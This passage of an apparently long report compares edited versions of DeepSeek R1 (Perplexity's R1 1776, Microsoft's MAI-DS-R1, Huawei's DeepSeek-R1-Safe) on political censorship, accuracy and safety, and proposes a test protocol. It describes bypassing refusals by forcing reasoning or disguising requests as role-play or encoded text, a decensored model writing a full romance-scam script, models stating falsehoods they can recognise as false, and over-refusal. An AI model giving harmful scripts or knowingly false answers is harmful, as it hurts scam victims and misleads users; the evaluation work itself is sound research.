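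Some censorship could remain despite a perfect score on 1,000 prompts. If a tester finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.3 percent for this test. That limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Perplexity has not published the prompts, the judges' instructions or how often the human and machine judges agreed.

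Perplexity's score for V3 is more than five times the rate that Naseh and colleagues found with their English questions. Perplexity's prompts cover several languages, and its judges also counted sanitised answers, which may both contribute to the gap. The two V3 rates and the 85 percent for R1 depend on such choices and aren't general properties of the models.

Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 reasons as well as R1. On MMLU (general knowledge), DROP (reading comprehension) and MATH-500, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME 2024, R1 1776 scored 79.8 percent and R1 scored 80.96 percent, a difference of about a third of a question on the 30-question exam.

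### The separate 70B version

Perplexity also published a smaller decensored model, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*. Its model card describes it as a distilled version of R1 1776, and the metadata lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as the starting model. This suggests that Perplexity trained DeepSeek's distilled model further on text from R1 1776, though Perplexity does not describe the training data. A tester should compare this version with DeepSeek's 70B model, not with Llama 3.3.

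Perplexity reports a censorship rate of 80.53 percent for DeepSeek's 70B model and 0.2 percent for its own. The rate for DeepSeek's model is more than 500 times what Naseh and colleagues found in the same model. Differences in language, scoring and how each team began the responses may explain much of that gap.

If Perplexity used the same prompts for both models, as its identical descriptions suggest, the 70B model censored nearly as much as R1. That would suggest that R1's censorship came mainly from DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. This evidence is limited because Perplexity had a commercial interest in showing a large improvement and outsiders cannot repeat its test.

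The edit had little effect on the 70B model's reasoning, with none of its scores on the five public benchmarks changing by more than 0.3 points. For three of them (AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the science test GPQA), Perplexity appears to have taken the pre-edit score from DeepSeek's paper, so differences in test conditions could hide a small change.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft made its version from R1, not from R1 1776. According to Microsoft (2025), data collection ended and training began in March 2025. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced the model, describe two sets of training data.

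The political set has about 350,000 examples, almost nine times as many as Perplexity used. Microsoft collected keywords, turned each into several questions and translated them into other languages. The second set contains 110,000 examples of requests that a model should decline or handle with care. It comes from the public training data for Tulu 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and makes up 24 percent of the total.

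According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card, R1 wrote the chains of thought and answers for both sets. Hassan and colleagues add that Microsoft's internal models helped with the political set. Using R1's own answers to correct it can work if R1 censors mainly by skipping its reasoning. A developer can force R1 to reason, keep the good answers and train the model to give them without being forced. Microsoft does not say whether it did this, or how it removed answers whose reasoning led to the official line.

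For the evaluation, Microsoft collected about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. It measured how many each model answered and used an internal Microsoft model to rate how well each response addressed the question, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered (%) | 30.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Satisfaction (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |

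The two edited models score about the same on the first measure, with a gap of 0.2 ± 0.4 points, or about seven prompts. Microsoft defines this measure as the share of previously blocked prompts that a model now answers, but R1 itself answered 30.7 percent. Either R1's behaviour varied between runs, or Microsoft chose some prompts by topic without checking that R1 blocked them.

Two statements about these results could mislead readers. Hassan and colleagues write that MAI-DS-R1 outperforms R1 "by 2.2x" at answering, but its score of 99.3 is 3.2 times R1's 30.7. The 2.2 is the increase divided by R1's score, whereas their 2.1 for satisfaction is the ratio of the two models' scores. In its model card's summary, Microsoft also writes that the model "blocked 99.3%" of samples, but according to the table, the model answered them.

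The edited models do differ in their satisfaction scores. Hassan and colleagues attribute R1 1776's lower score to "templated responses", which were factual but sometimes irrelevant. This criticism is useful because an uncensored answer can still fail to address the question. But the judge was a Microsoft model, and Microsoft models helped write the training answers, so it may have scored a familiar style higher.

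### Safety and reasoning after the two decensoring edits

Microsoft also tested all three models on 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used a public classifier to judge the responses. The table shows the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer. The last row and the number of prompts in each group are calculated from Microsoft's percentages.

| Type of request | Prompts | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
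|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 159 | 25.8 | 28.9 | 12.6 |
| With accompanying text | 81 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 32.1 |
| For copyrighted material | 80 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 26.3 |
| All | 320 | 44.1 | 48.1 | 20.9 |
| All except copyright | 240 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 19.2 |

R1 1776 gave slightly more harmful answers than R1, but the difference of 4.1 ± 7.7 points could be due to chance. The largest rise was on misinformation, from 50.0 to 64.8 percent, or eight more harmful answers out of about 54. This rise is also within the margin of error. Misinformation is close in subject to what Perplexity changed, so a larger test of that category would be worthwhile.

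MAI-DS-R1 gave 74 fewer harmful answers than R1, and copyright requests accounted for 39 of the 74. When Microsoft asked for the lyrics of a well-known song, R1 and R1 1776 both tried to supply them and MAI-DS-R1 declined. Without the copyright requests, harmful answers fell by 43 percent, less than the "more than half" that Hassan and colleagues report. The remaining drop of 14.6 ± 7.8 points is still a clear improvement. When asked for a romance scam script, R1 framed its reply as a lesson in spotting scams, R1 1776 wrote a full script with replies to the victim's objections, and MAI-DS-R1 refused.

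The rate of harmful content in the chain of thought was 39.4 percent for R1, 32.5 percent for R1 1776 and 13.4 percent for MAI-DS-R1. R1 1776's lower rate may not reflect a real improvement over R1. Microsoft lists 67 parse errors (outputs that its software could not read) for R1 1776's chains of thought and 26 for R1's. If Microsoft counted these as harmless, the rates among readable chains would be nearly the same, at 41 percent for R1 1776 and 43 percent for R1.

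Microsoft's reasoning tests showed that R1 1776 was worse than R1 at mathematics in Chinese, a side effect Perplexity had missed. On a set of 250 school mathematics problems in Chinese, R1 scored 88.0 percent, R1 1776 79.6 percent and MAI-DS-R1 90.0 percent. R1 1776's loss is therefore 8.4 ± 6.4 points. On the English version, the three models scored within a point of each other. The four public benchmarks Perplexity reported for R1 1776 could not have shown the loss, because all four are in English.

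R1 1776 also scored 2 to 6 points lower than R1 on every one of Microsoft's coding tests. No single gap is conclusive, but safety retraining had a similar effect on the distilled models. MAI-DS-R1 had no comparable drop, and its score on one coding task, completing partly written programs, rose from 26 to 54 percent. Neither political questions nor safety examples teach programming, so the gain probably has more to do with the form of the responses. For example, Microsoft limited responses to 8,000 tokens in the combined coding test, and a model that reasons more briefly is less likely to reach the limit before it finishes.

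### Huawei and Zhejiang University's DeepSeek-R1-Safe

The third edit went in the opposite direction. Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, according to *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, a September 2025 Reuters report in The Standard. A company that runs the downloaded weights does not have DeepSeek's online filter, so the weights alone have to satisfy the regulator. DeepSeek does not appear to have been involved in the project.

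Zhejiang University and Huawei describe the training in their repository, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework"). They wrote a corpus in Chinese and English based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example includes an approved response and a chain of thought that reasons about safety. They fine-tuned R1 with added safety constraints, applied reinforcement learning, and then tested both safety and general ability. The published description does not give the size of the corpus or the reward used in reinforcement learning.

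According to results Huawei announced on its WeChat account, the version was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful issues, including toxic speech, incitement to illegal activities and politically sensitive content. Jackson (2025) counts 14 types of threat in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*. The success rate fell to about 40 percent when requests were disguised as role-play, fictional scenarios or encoded text.

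Huawei also gives an overall score of 83 percent. If this is a weighted average of the two results, and *w* is the share of plain requests, then

$$100w + 40(1-w) = 83, \qquad w \approx 0.72$$

With equal numbers of plain and disguised requests, the same model would score 70 percent. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests, which Huawei's reported figures do not include.

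Huawei says its version scored 8 to 15 percent higher than R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B. That means the other two scored about 68 to 77 percent, depending on whether Huawei means percentage points or relative gains. R1 was already fairly successful by Huawei's standard, and the edit improved it modestly.

None of these figures measures political censorship separately. The Standard opens by applying the "nearly 100 percent" figure to politically sensitive topics, but the statement it quotes covers all the categories together. It is also unclear what counts as success on a political question. A refusal presumably does, and an answer that repeats the official position may too. Measuring the political effect requires the same side-by-side comparison of answers as for China Unicom's retrained R1, which is also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

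### The three edits compared

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Safe (Huawei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Answer politically censored questions | Answer them and refuse more harmful requests | Avoid harmful and politically sensitive content |
| Data | 40,000 user prompts; source of answers undisclosed | About 350,000 political and 110,000 safety examples; answers from R1 and internal models | Chinese and English corpus based on laws and "core values"; size not given |
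| Method | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
| Judges of success | Human annotators and unnamed language models | An internal Microsoft model; a public classifier for harm | Not named |
| Reported side effects | None found by Perplexity; Microsoft found weaker Chinese mathematics and coding | No general loss of reasoning; refusals of harmless prompts not reported | Performance loss under 1 percent |
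| Openness | Weights public; prompts and answers unpublished | Weights and safety data public; political data unpublished | Weights public; repository holds code to run the model, not the corpus |

The weights of all three are public, so outsiders can test them. DeepSeek-R1-Safe is the hardest to test as published, because its script needs at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers.

### Choosing topics and answers

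A list of censored topics depends on what its compilers already know about the censorship, and it is often unclear where a censored topic begins and ends. Microsoft's example of a prompt on a blocked topic is a request for the pros and cons of population control, with no mention of China. In a case described by eWeek, Perplexity asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 gave no financial forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese retaliation against American companies. A developer who edits only the obvious historical and political topics could miss questions like these. An automated search for refused topics, such as the one Rager and colleagues built, can extend the list but may not find slanted answers.

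Some developers may be able to avoid the problem by distilling only the ability they need. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026) describes a test by the American company CTGT, which trained a model for financial reasoning on outputs from the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence for them, while the distilled model acknowledged the evidence. This fits Sumit and colleagues' results with hidden refusals. But CTGT has a commercial interest in the result because it sells distilled models, and the Nvidia question shows that financial data can also contain political answers.

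The developer also has to decide whose answers count as correct. Perplexity calls its model's answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual", and that standard works for many censored questions. Evidence can settle whether soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but not whether Taiwan should be independent, and a forecast of how China would react to independence is a judgement about the future. If the training answers take a side on such questions, the training replaces one political position with another. If they describe each side's position and who holds it, the model may stay more neutral, but a judge looking for evasion could mark such answers down. None of the three developers has published its political training answers, so outsiders have to infer the chosen standard from the models' behaviour.

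### Choosing languages and protecting safety refusals

Because R1 censors more in some languages than in others, an edit that removes censorship in English may leave more of it in Chinese. Perplexity started from prompts that users had written in several languages, whereas Microsoft translated its questions. Translation is an easy way to cover the same topics in every language, but it can miss the terms and allusions that native speakers use.

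A model can have a high average score and still fail often in one language. If Microsoft divided its prompts evenly, it used about 300 per language. R1 1776 failed on about 30 prompts in total. If all of those were in one language, it would fail about 10 percent of the time in that language and still score 99.1 percent overall. A developer should publish results for each language, and should also test reasoning in each, because R1 1776 got worse at mathematics in Chinese.

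Decensoring can also weaken safety refusals. If every training example answers a sensitive question, the model may learn to answer more readily in general. The available descriptions of R1 1776 mention no safety data, and Microsoft's test neither proves nor rules out a small loss of safety. Adding safety examples to the training reduces the risk, as Yong and Bach showed with another reasoning model and as the HarmBench results for MAI-DS-R1 suggest. Safety examples can also cause excessive refusals, which Microsoft does not report testing for. The safe prompts in XSTest could be used to check MAI-DS-R1 for this. WildJailbreak would be a poor source of harmful prompts for testing the model, because part of Microsoft's safety data comes from it.

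Huawei and Zhejiang University trained their version of R1 on a corpus that combined safety and political data. A company outside China that wants a model that is better at refusing dangerous requests, but without the political restrictions, cannot get that from their version. It would have to train the original R1 on safety data that leaves out the politics.

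## Checking that the censorship is gone from every released copy

Perplexity, Microsoft and Huawei each tested their own edits, mainly by counting how many questions a model answered or refused. But a model can answer every question and still get the facts wrong or repeat Beijing's position. A fuller check has four layers:

1. Does the model answer, or does it refuse, evade the question or recite a stock statement?
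2. Is the answer accurate?
3. On questions that evidence cannot settle, whose position does the answer take?
4. Does the model still refuse requests that could cause harm?

Censorship test results apply only to the copy tested, meaning one set of weights at one numerical precision, run with particular software. R1 1776, Perplexity's decensored R1, is the best example because two academic teams and a rival company have tested it or its smaller version.

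### Does R1 1776 answer?

Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 all 10,030 of their questions, each of which R1 had censored. It refused none of them and never gave a stock statement, which puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 0.03 percent. In Microsoft's test, which covered 11 languages, R1 1776 answered 99.1 percent of prompts.

The 0.03 percent limit applies only to English questions like these. Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's API (the interface programs use to send requests to its servers) rather than the downloadable weights, and the two can behave differently. They found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, censors very little when run locally but much more in the company's own web chat.

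### Are its answers accurate?

For the second layer, Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776 with the original R1, which they forced to reason before answering. They used 600 questions from their set, with 200 from Reddit, 200 from Twitter and 200 written by GPT-4o. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, each judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 also judged which was closer to the answer from a third OpenAI model, o3-mini-high. The margins of error below are calculated for a sample of 600.

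| Comparison | Judge | Chose R1, made to reason (%) | Chose R1 1776 (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | GPT-4.1 | 58.17 | 41.83 | ±3.9 |
| More accurate | o3 | 62.50 | 37.50 | ±3.9 |
| Closer to o3-mini-high | GPT-4.1 | 69.83 | 30.17 | ±3.7 |

Chance in the selection of questions does not explain R1's lead, since all three margins exclude an even split. But 62.5 percent does not mean that R1 was accurate 62.5 percent of the time. The judge had to choose even when both answers were right or both were wrong. Let *a* be the share of questions on which R1's answer was more accurate and *b* the share on which R1 1776's was. If the judge splits its choices evenly on the rest, it picks R1 with frequency

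$$a + \frac{1-a-b}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

so *a* − *b* is 16 points according to GPT-4.1 and 25 points according to o3. Neither figure shows how many answers contained an error.

The mix of questions also matters, because GPT-4o wrote a third of the sample but only 10.3 percent of the full set. Many of its questions ask about a named person or event, where a model can easily invent details. If R1's lead comes mostly from those questions, it would be smaller on questions that people post on social media. Separate results for each source would show whether that is the case.

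One of the GPT-4o questions was about how the work of Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident, related to wider political developments. R1 1776 described him as a former student leader and a key organiser of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and said he co-wrote Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. According to its explanation, Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement in the late 1970s, and he signed Charter 08 but did not write it. R1 got these points right and mentioned that he had founded the China Democracy Party.

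This answer easily passes the first layer because it discusses a banned subject at length, criticises the government and contains no official slogans. A judge checking only for evasion would give it full marks, even though much of the biography is invented.

Perplexity's training may have caused such errors. If the 40,000 training answers contained facts that R1 had not learned, they may have trained the model to state details confidently whether or not it had learned them. This is conjecture, because Perplexity has not published the answers. A tester could check it by asking R1 and R1 1776 about dissidents from other countries. If R1 1776 also did worse than R1 on those questions, the training probably harmed its factual accuracy overall.

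Naseh and colleagues point out that making R1 reason costs almost nothing, whereas retraining a model of this size is expensive. Their method may therefore suit someone who only wants answers from R1, but it left a few answers censored and requires control over how the model's response begins, which users of ordinary chat services do not have.

### How far to trust the judges

The margins of error above account for chance in which questions were selected, but not for mistakes by the judges. A language model judging from memory can be wrong about an obscure dissident, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

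The similar totals also don't show that the judges agreed on individual questions. GPT-4.1 chose R1 349 times and o3 chose it 375 times, so they could have made the same choice on anywhere from 124 to 574 of the 600 questions. A tester should publish the agreement rate and have people check a sample of answers against sources.

*Model Audit*, a web page that compares models' political answers in Chinese and English, uses a more careful design. It uses a panel of six models as judges, randomises the order of the answers, and leaves out prompts that a model refused in either language, because judges usually prefer a substantive answer to a refusal. In a test of decensoring, refusals belong in the first layer, and leaving them out of the second keeps a judge from counting them as factual errors.

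### Whose position does the answer take?

A discussion on R1 1776's Hugging Face page shows why this needs a separate check. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, the user iliang reports asking the model in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. The model's chain of thought included a plan to stay neutral, but also to avoid words such as "president" and to match the Chinese government's position. It answered that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times, and ended by predicting unification in the first person plural.

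Microsoft's count of answered prompts could include this answer as a success. Another user replied that nothing in it was obviously incorrect and quoted three US-China joint communiqués. In the 1979 communiqué, however, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" without adopting it, while the model presented that position as its own. One exchange, with no details of the copy that produced it, can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to test in Chinese.

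Naseh and colleagues treated o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China and took R1's 69.83 percent as a sign that R1 1776 may still be biased. This reasoning has three problems. First, GPT-4.1 may have responded to similarities in length, structure or caution as well as in political position. Second, the researchers had also used o3-mini-high to remove questions it flagged as harmful, so they tested it only on questions it had already accepted. Third, closeness to one American model measures agreement with that model, so if o3-mini-high leans towards the US government's view, a more neutral model would score worse.

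American models also differ in how often they refuse political requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write flyers and poems criticising political figures. On average they refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14 percent about freer countries, but rates varied widely by model. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five for protest flyers about Xi Jinping. On *Model Audit*'s prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent in at least one language, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 22.5 percent. A tester who used Claude Sonnet 4 as the standard would reach different conclusions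 from one who used Grok.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, also compared R1 with o3-mini-high, using 1,200 questions in several languages to look for Chinese state propaganda and hostility to the United States. Specific measures like these are easier to interpret than overall closeness to another model, because a reader can disagree with the definition and still use the results.

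A tester could also check decensoring without a reference model. For each disputed question, the tester would list the main positions and who holds them, such as the governments in Beijing, Taipei and Washington. Annotators would then record whether the answer endorses each position, attributes it to someone or leaves it out. The Taiwan answer above endorsed Beijing's view, and a neutral answer would attribute all three governments' positions to them.

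### Does it still refuse harmful requests?

Microsoft's HarmBench test is the main evidence for the fourth layer, but its 320 prompts were too few to show whether R1 1776 had become less safe than R1. Reducing the margin of error from 7.7 points to 4 would take about 1,200 prompts.

XSTest can show whether the model now refuses too many harmless prompts. According to Zhou and colleagues, it has 25 safe prompts of each of ten types. One extra refusal changes a type's score by 4 percentage points, so only the total is useful for comparing two versions.

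### The censorship that returned at 8 bits

Quantizing the model could change all of these results. Rager and colleagues ran their automated search for refused topics on Perplexity's 70B version at two levels of precision. The model refused none of the Chinese political topics at 16 bits, but at 8 bits it refused topics in ten groups, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights and Covid-19.

The 8-bit copy's refusals looked like those of the model before decensoring. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it left its chain of thought empty and gave R1's standard refusal, while the 16-bit copy reasoned about the protests and the crackdown and then described them. Rager and colleagues saw this difference in both English and Chinese.

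Perplexity's own API showed similar censorship. An engineer at the company confirmed that the service ran a quantized version, although Perplexity had evaluated an unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Until then, its published scores came from a different copy of the model than the one its customers were using.

This makes the result of zero censored answers in 10,030 harder to interpret. Naseh and colleagues used the same company's API but do not say when. They may have tested after the fix, or the service may have handled the full model differently from the 70B version. Either way, their result does not cover downloaded quantized copies.

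The search also found that the 8-bit copy still refused topics in most groups of harmful requests. The exceptions included drugs, academic dishonesty and environmental destruction, all of which DeepSeek's 70B distilled model refused. Rager and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the 16-bit copy, so either Perplexity's training or the quantization could explain the difference. Because they looked only for refusals, they could not tell whether either copy gave slanted answers.

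Quantization is hard to avoid with a model this large. The full R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, which take up 1,342 gigabytes. A server with eight 94-gigabyte graphics processors has 752 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the model only if the weights are quantized to 8 bits or fewer.

### How rounding could undo an edit

A common form of 8-bit quantization divides the weights into groups and gives each group a step size *s*, equal to its largest absolute weight divided by 127. It then replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of the step:

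$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

Suppose decensoring changed a weight by *d*, which is smaller than the step *s*. The stored value changes only if the edit moved the weight across the midpoint between two multiples of *s*, which has a probability of about *d*/*s*. In a made-up example where the largest weight in the group is 0.5, the step is about 0.0039. An edit of 0.0002 then has about a 5 percent chance of changing the stored value, so about 95 percent of weights edited by that amount are stored as if they had never been edited.

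Rounding leaves most weights unchanged, but the few that do change move by a full rounding step, about 20 times the intended amount. These two effects cancel out on average, so a decensoring edit spread over thousands of weights keeps roughly its original strength, with random error added.

Rager and colleagues did not test a mechanism, so the following explanation is conjecture. The added error could matter most where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. In Cyberey and Evans's tests of DeepSeek's distilled models, a single token, either one line break or two, determined whether the model reasoned or left its chain of thought empty. If Perplexity's training made the token that leads to reasoning only slightly more likely than the other, a small error could reverse that.

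Random error alone doesn't explain this well. If the choice were that close, the 16-bit copy should also refuse now and then, but Rager and colleagues report no refusals from it in these groups. Perhaps the edit depends on layers where a few very large weights make the rounding steps unusually coarse. Or the researchers may have run the two copies with software that started the chain of thought differently, which would change how often each copy skipped its reasoning.

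Egashira and colleagues, whom Rager and colleagues cite, showed in 2025 that quantization, which rounds a model's weights, can change the model's behaviour considerably if an attacker has prepared the weights for that purpose. Nothing suggests that anyone did so here.

A direct test would quantize DeepSeek's 70B distilled model and Perplexity's version with the same software, start every response the same way, and compare the probabilities of one and two line breaks at each precision. If the gap between the two models narrowed at 8 bits, that would support the idea that the choice between one and two line breaks is close. If the gap stayed the same, something else would have to be the cause.

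### Fine-tunes of R1 1776

In November 2025, Perplexity's page for the full R1 1776 showed 57,030 downloads of the model in the previous month and 25 versions made from it. These included fine-tunes, quantized versions, a merge and an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights loaded on top of the original. None of the tests described above covered any of these versions.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally bring the censorship back. In Naseh and colleagues' distillation experiment, ten censored answers were enough to make a Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan. A developer who fine-tunes R1 1776 on text written by the original R1 could include that many by accident. R1 1776 may respond differently from Qwen, so this risk needs to be tested.

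### Merges and the Chimera models

The best-documented merge of R1 comes from the German company TNG Technology Consulting, which made it without any further training. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, describe how they combined R1 with V3-0324, the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3. For each block of weights *W* (a tensor), the merged value is

$$W = \lambda_1 W_{\text{V3-0324}} + \lambda_2 W_{\text{R1}}, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$$

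They could also set a threshold, so that any tensor that differed little between the two models kept V3-0324's values.

R1 and V3-0324 are both built from "experts", blocks of weights that specialise during training. Each expert layer has one expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, of which the model selects eight per token. TNG's released model, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, takes all of its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It reasoned about as well as R1 while writing about 40 percent fewer tokens. By late May 2025, one hosting platform was processing almost 5 billion tokens a day with it.

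The Chimera contains weights from the original R1 and none from R1 1776, so it does not inherit Perplexity's decensoring. Klagges and colleagues tested it on general conversation, competition mathematics and programming, but not on political questions or harmful requests. How much it censors cannot be inferred from its parents' results either, because Naseh and colleagues tested the December version of V3 and not V3-0324, and because a merged model could censor more or less than both of its parents.

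One of TNG's experiments shows why averaging the parents' rates would be unreliable. Klagges and colleagues varied R1's share λ₂, began each response with the marker that opens a chain of thought, and counted how often the model later closed the chain and went on to an answer. Reasoning ability improved gradually as R1's share increased, but the closing marker appeared almost all at once, at a share of about 0.504. R1's political censorship usually involves closing the chain immediately, so it might also appear suddenly at some share. Testing for this directly takes little compute compared with training.

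The same arithmetic applies to merges made with R1 1776. If *R* is R1's weights and *R* + *d* is R1 1776's, a merge that gives R1 1776 a share λ and R1 the rest has weights *R* + λ*d*. It keeps only a fraction λ of the edit, and the censorship could return well before λ reaches zero. A threshold could remove even more of the edit, because with R1 as the base model, every tensor that Perplexity changed only slightly would go back to R1's values. Anyone assessing the one merge on Perplexity's page would need to know its other parent, the shares and any threshold.

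The parent models of TNG's later R1T2 Chimera are R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. *IsabeLLM* (2026), which uses language models to write machine-checked proofs, replaced R1 with R1T2 because it was faster, and found that R1T2 needed an average of 1.06 attempts per successful proof, compared with 1.31 for R1. These results provide no evidence about how R1T2 answers political questions.

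Each released copy could be tested with a method that the website SpeechMap has used on several Chinese models. SpeechMap asked the models 50 questions on topics sensitive in China, in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control, and another model labelled each response complete, evasive or a denial (China Media Project, 2025). The labels identify evasions as well as refusals, but 50 questions are too few to show that a model is free of censorship. Even if a model failed none of them, its true failure rate could be as high as 6 percent.

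The table shows what these studies tested. A dash means that none of them reports a result.

| Version | Answers political questions | Accuracy | Position | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776, full size | Naseh and colleagues (English); Microsoft (11 languages) | Naseh and colleagues | Closeness to o3-mini-high only | Microsoft, 320 prompts |
| R1 1776 70B, 16-bit | Rager and colleagues; Perplexity | – | – | – |
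| R1 1776 70B, 8-bit | Rager and colleagues | – | – | Rager and colleagues, by topic |
| 25 versions made from R1 1776 | – | – | – | – |
| R1T and R1T2 Chimera | – | – | – | – |

### A short test protocol

The steps below would fill most of those gaps for a single version. The sample sizes come from the formulas for margins and for zero failures.

1. Record the exact copy: the weights file, the precision, the software and the characters that begin each response. Leave the model free to skip its reasoning. Test at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and test any hosted service separately.
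2. Ask 300 political questions in each of four languages: English, Chinese in simplified characters, Chinese in traditional characters, and Korean, in which R1 censored less than in Chinese. At three precisions, this makes 3,600 responses. No censored answers among 300 puts the rate for that language and precision below about 1 percent.
3. Put the same questions to the unedited model under the same conditions, as a baseline.
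4. Compare accuracy on 600 questions with the unedited model, made to reason first. Randomise the order of the answers, use judges from at least two developers, and have people check 100 pairs against sources. Count false statements as well as preferences.
5. Ask 100 disputed questions in each language. Have two annotators record which positions each answer adopts, attributes or omits.
6. Run 1,200 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 safe ones on both models, scoring the answer and the chain of thought separately.
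7. Repeat steps 2 and 6 for every new fine-tune, merge or quantized copy. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at the precision that most users will run.

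## Whether the censorship can be separated from the rest of the model

Perplexity's edit stopped R1's refusals. However, AI judges found the edited model, R1 1776, less accurate than the original R1 was when made to reason, and an 8-bit copy of R1 1776's smaller version began refusing again. The edit may have been clumsy, or the censorship may have involved more than refusals. Or perhaps no edit could have produced the "unbiased" model Perplexity advertised. Each explanation fits a different view of what censorship in a language model is.

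### Three views of what an edit removes

On the thin-layer view, post-training taught R1 when to withhold an answer but did not change its knowledge. The best argument for this is that Naseh and colleagues removed nearly all of R1's censorship on their questions just by making it reason. The behavior also takes little training to add, since ten examples were enough for a Qwen model. If this view is right, a developer should be able to remove the censorship without affecting the model's knowledge, reasoning or safety refusals.

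On the view that the censorship is entangled with the rest of the model, refusals are only the most visible part of a wider change. R1 also learned stock statements, euphemisms and which facts to leave out. Some of this may come from pretraining on Chinese web text from which censors had already deleted material, and removing the refusals can't restore facts that were missing from that text. An edit aimed at refusals would then produce a model that answers everything, but with slants and omissions that users find harder to notice than a refusal.

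Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that there is no unbiased model underneath to recover. In his view, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and pretraining already reflects the norms and omissions of its text. Undoing the later training would therefore expose an earlier set of values. Whoever edits the model must also choose which answers count as correct, so "unbiased" means close to those answers. Lin's argument is conceptual and includes no new experiments. He describes R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned.

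The thin-layer and entangled views disagree about how the model works. The no-neutral-core view is about where an edit can end up, so it could be true together with either. The three views predict different results in at least three tests:

| Test | Thin layer | Entangled | No neutral core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to be honest about unrelated subjects | Nearly all the suppressed facts return | Some facts return, but false and slanted claims remain | Facts may return, but answers to disputed questions follow the new data |
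| Remove only the refusals | Accurate answers appear | Vague, slanted or invented answers appear | Answers take whatever position the earlier training favoured |
| Score the same answers against a different reference | The ranking of versions stays the same | The ranking stays the same | The ranking changes on disputed questions |

### Whether the facts are still there

The best evidence on suppressed knowledge comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also reads images. The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 censored topics, picked the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and kept 90 of them for the final test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini supplied a list of facts for each question,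 over 1,500 in total, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked them.

They then compared ways of getting truthful answers, including fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China. They collected ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. The smaller model recovered 26 percent of the facts before this fine-tuning and 73 percent afterwards. Because the training examples contained none of the facts, the model must have learned them before the fine-tuning.

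This strongly supports the thin-layer view, though 73 percent is what an investigator can extract from ten answers, and a user who asks once would see less. The remaining 27 percent may include facts that censorship removed, facts that an 8-billion-parameter model never learned, and facts that it didn't mention. No method eliminated false answers in either model, as the entangled view predicts.

The models could also recognise their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its answers as if another model had written them, it classified them as true or false almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. A model that had lost the facts would do badly on this test. Asking the models directly to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model admitted to errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

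The team also tested DeepSeek-R1-0528 with the two best methods that don't require access to a model's weights. One had the model continue a document instead of answering as an assistant, and the other showed it truthful answers to unrelated questions first. R1-0528's average honesty score started below 30 out of 100, and both methods raised it considerably. So this version of R1 also contains information that it normally leaves out of its answers. The team did not try the honesty fine-tuning on R1-0528 because of the model's size.

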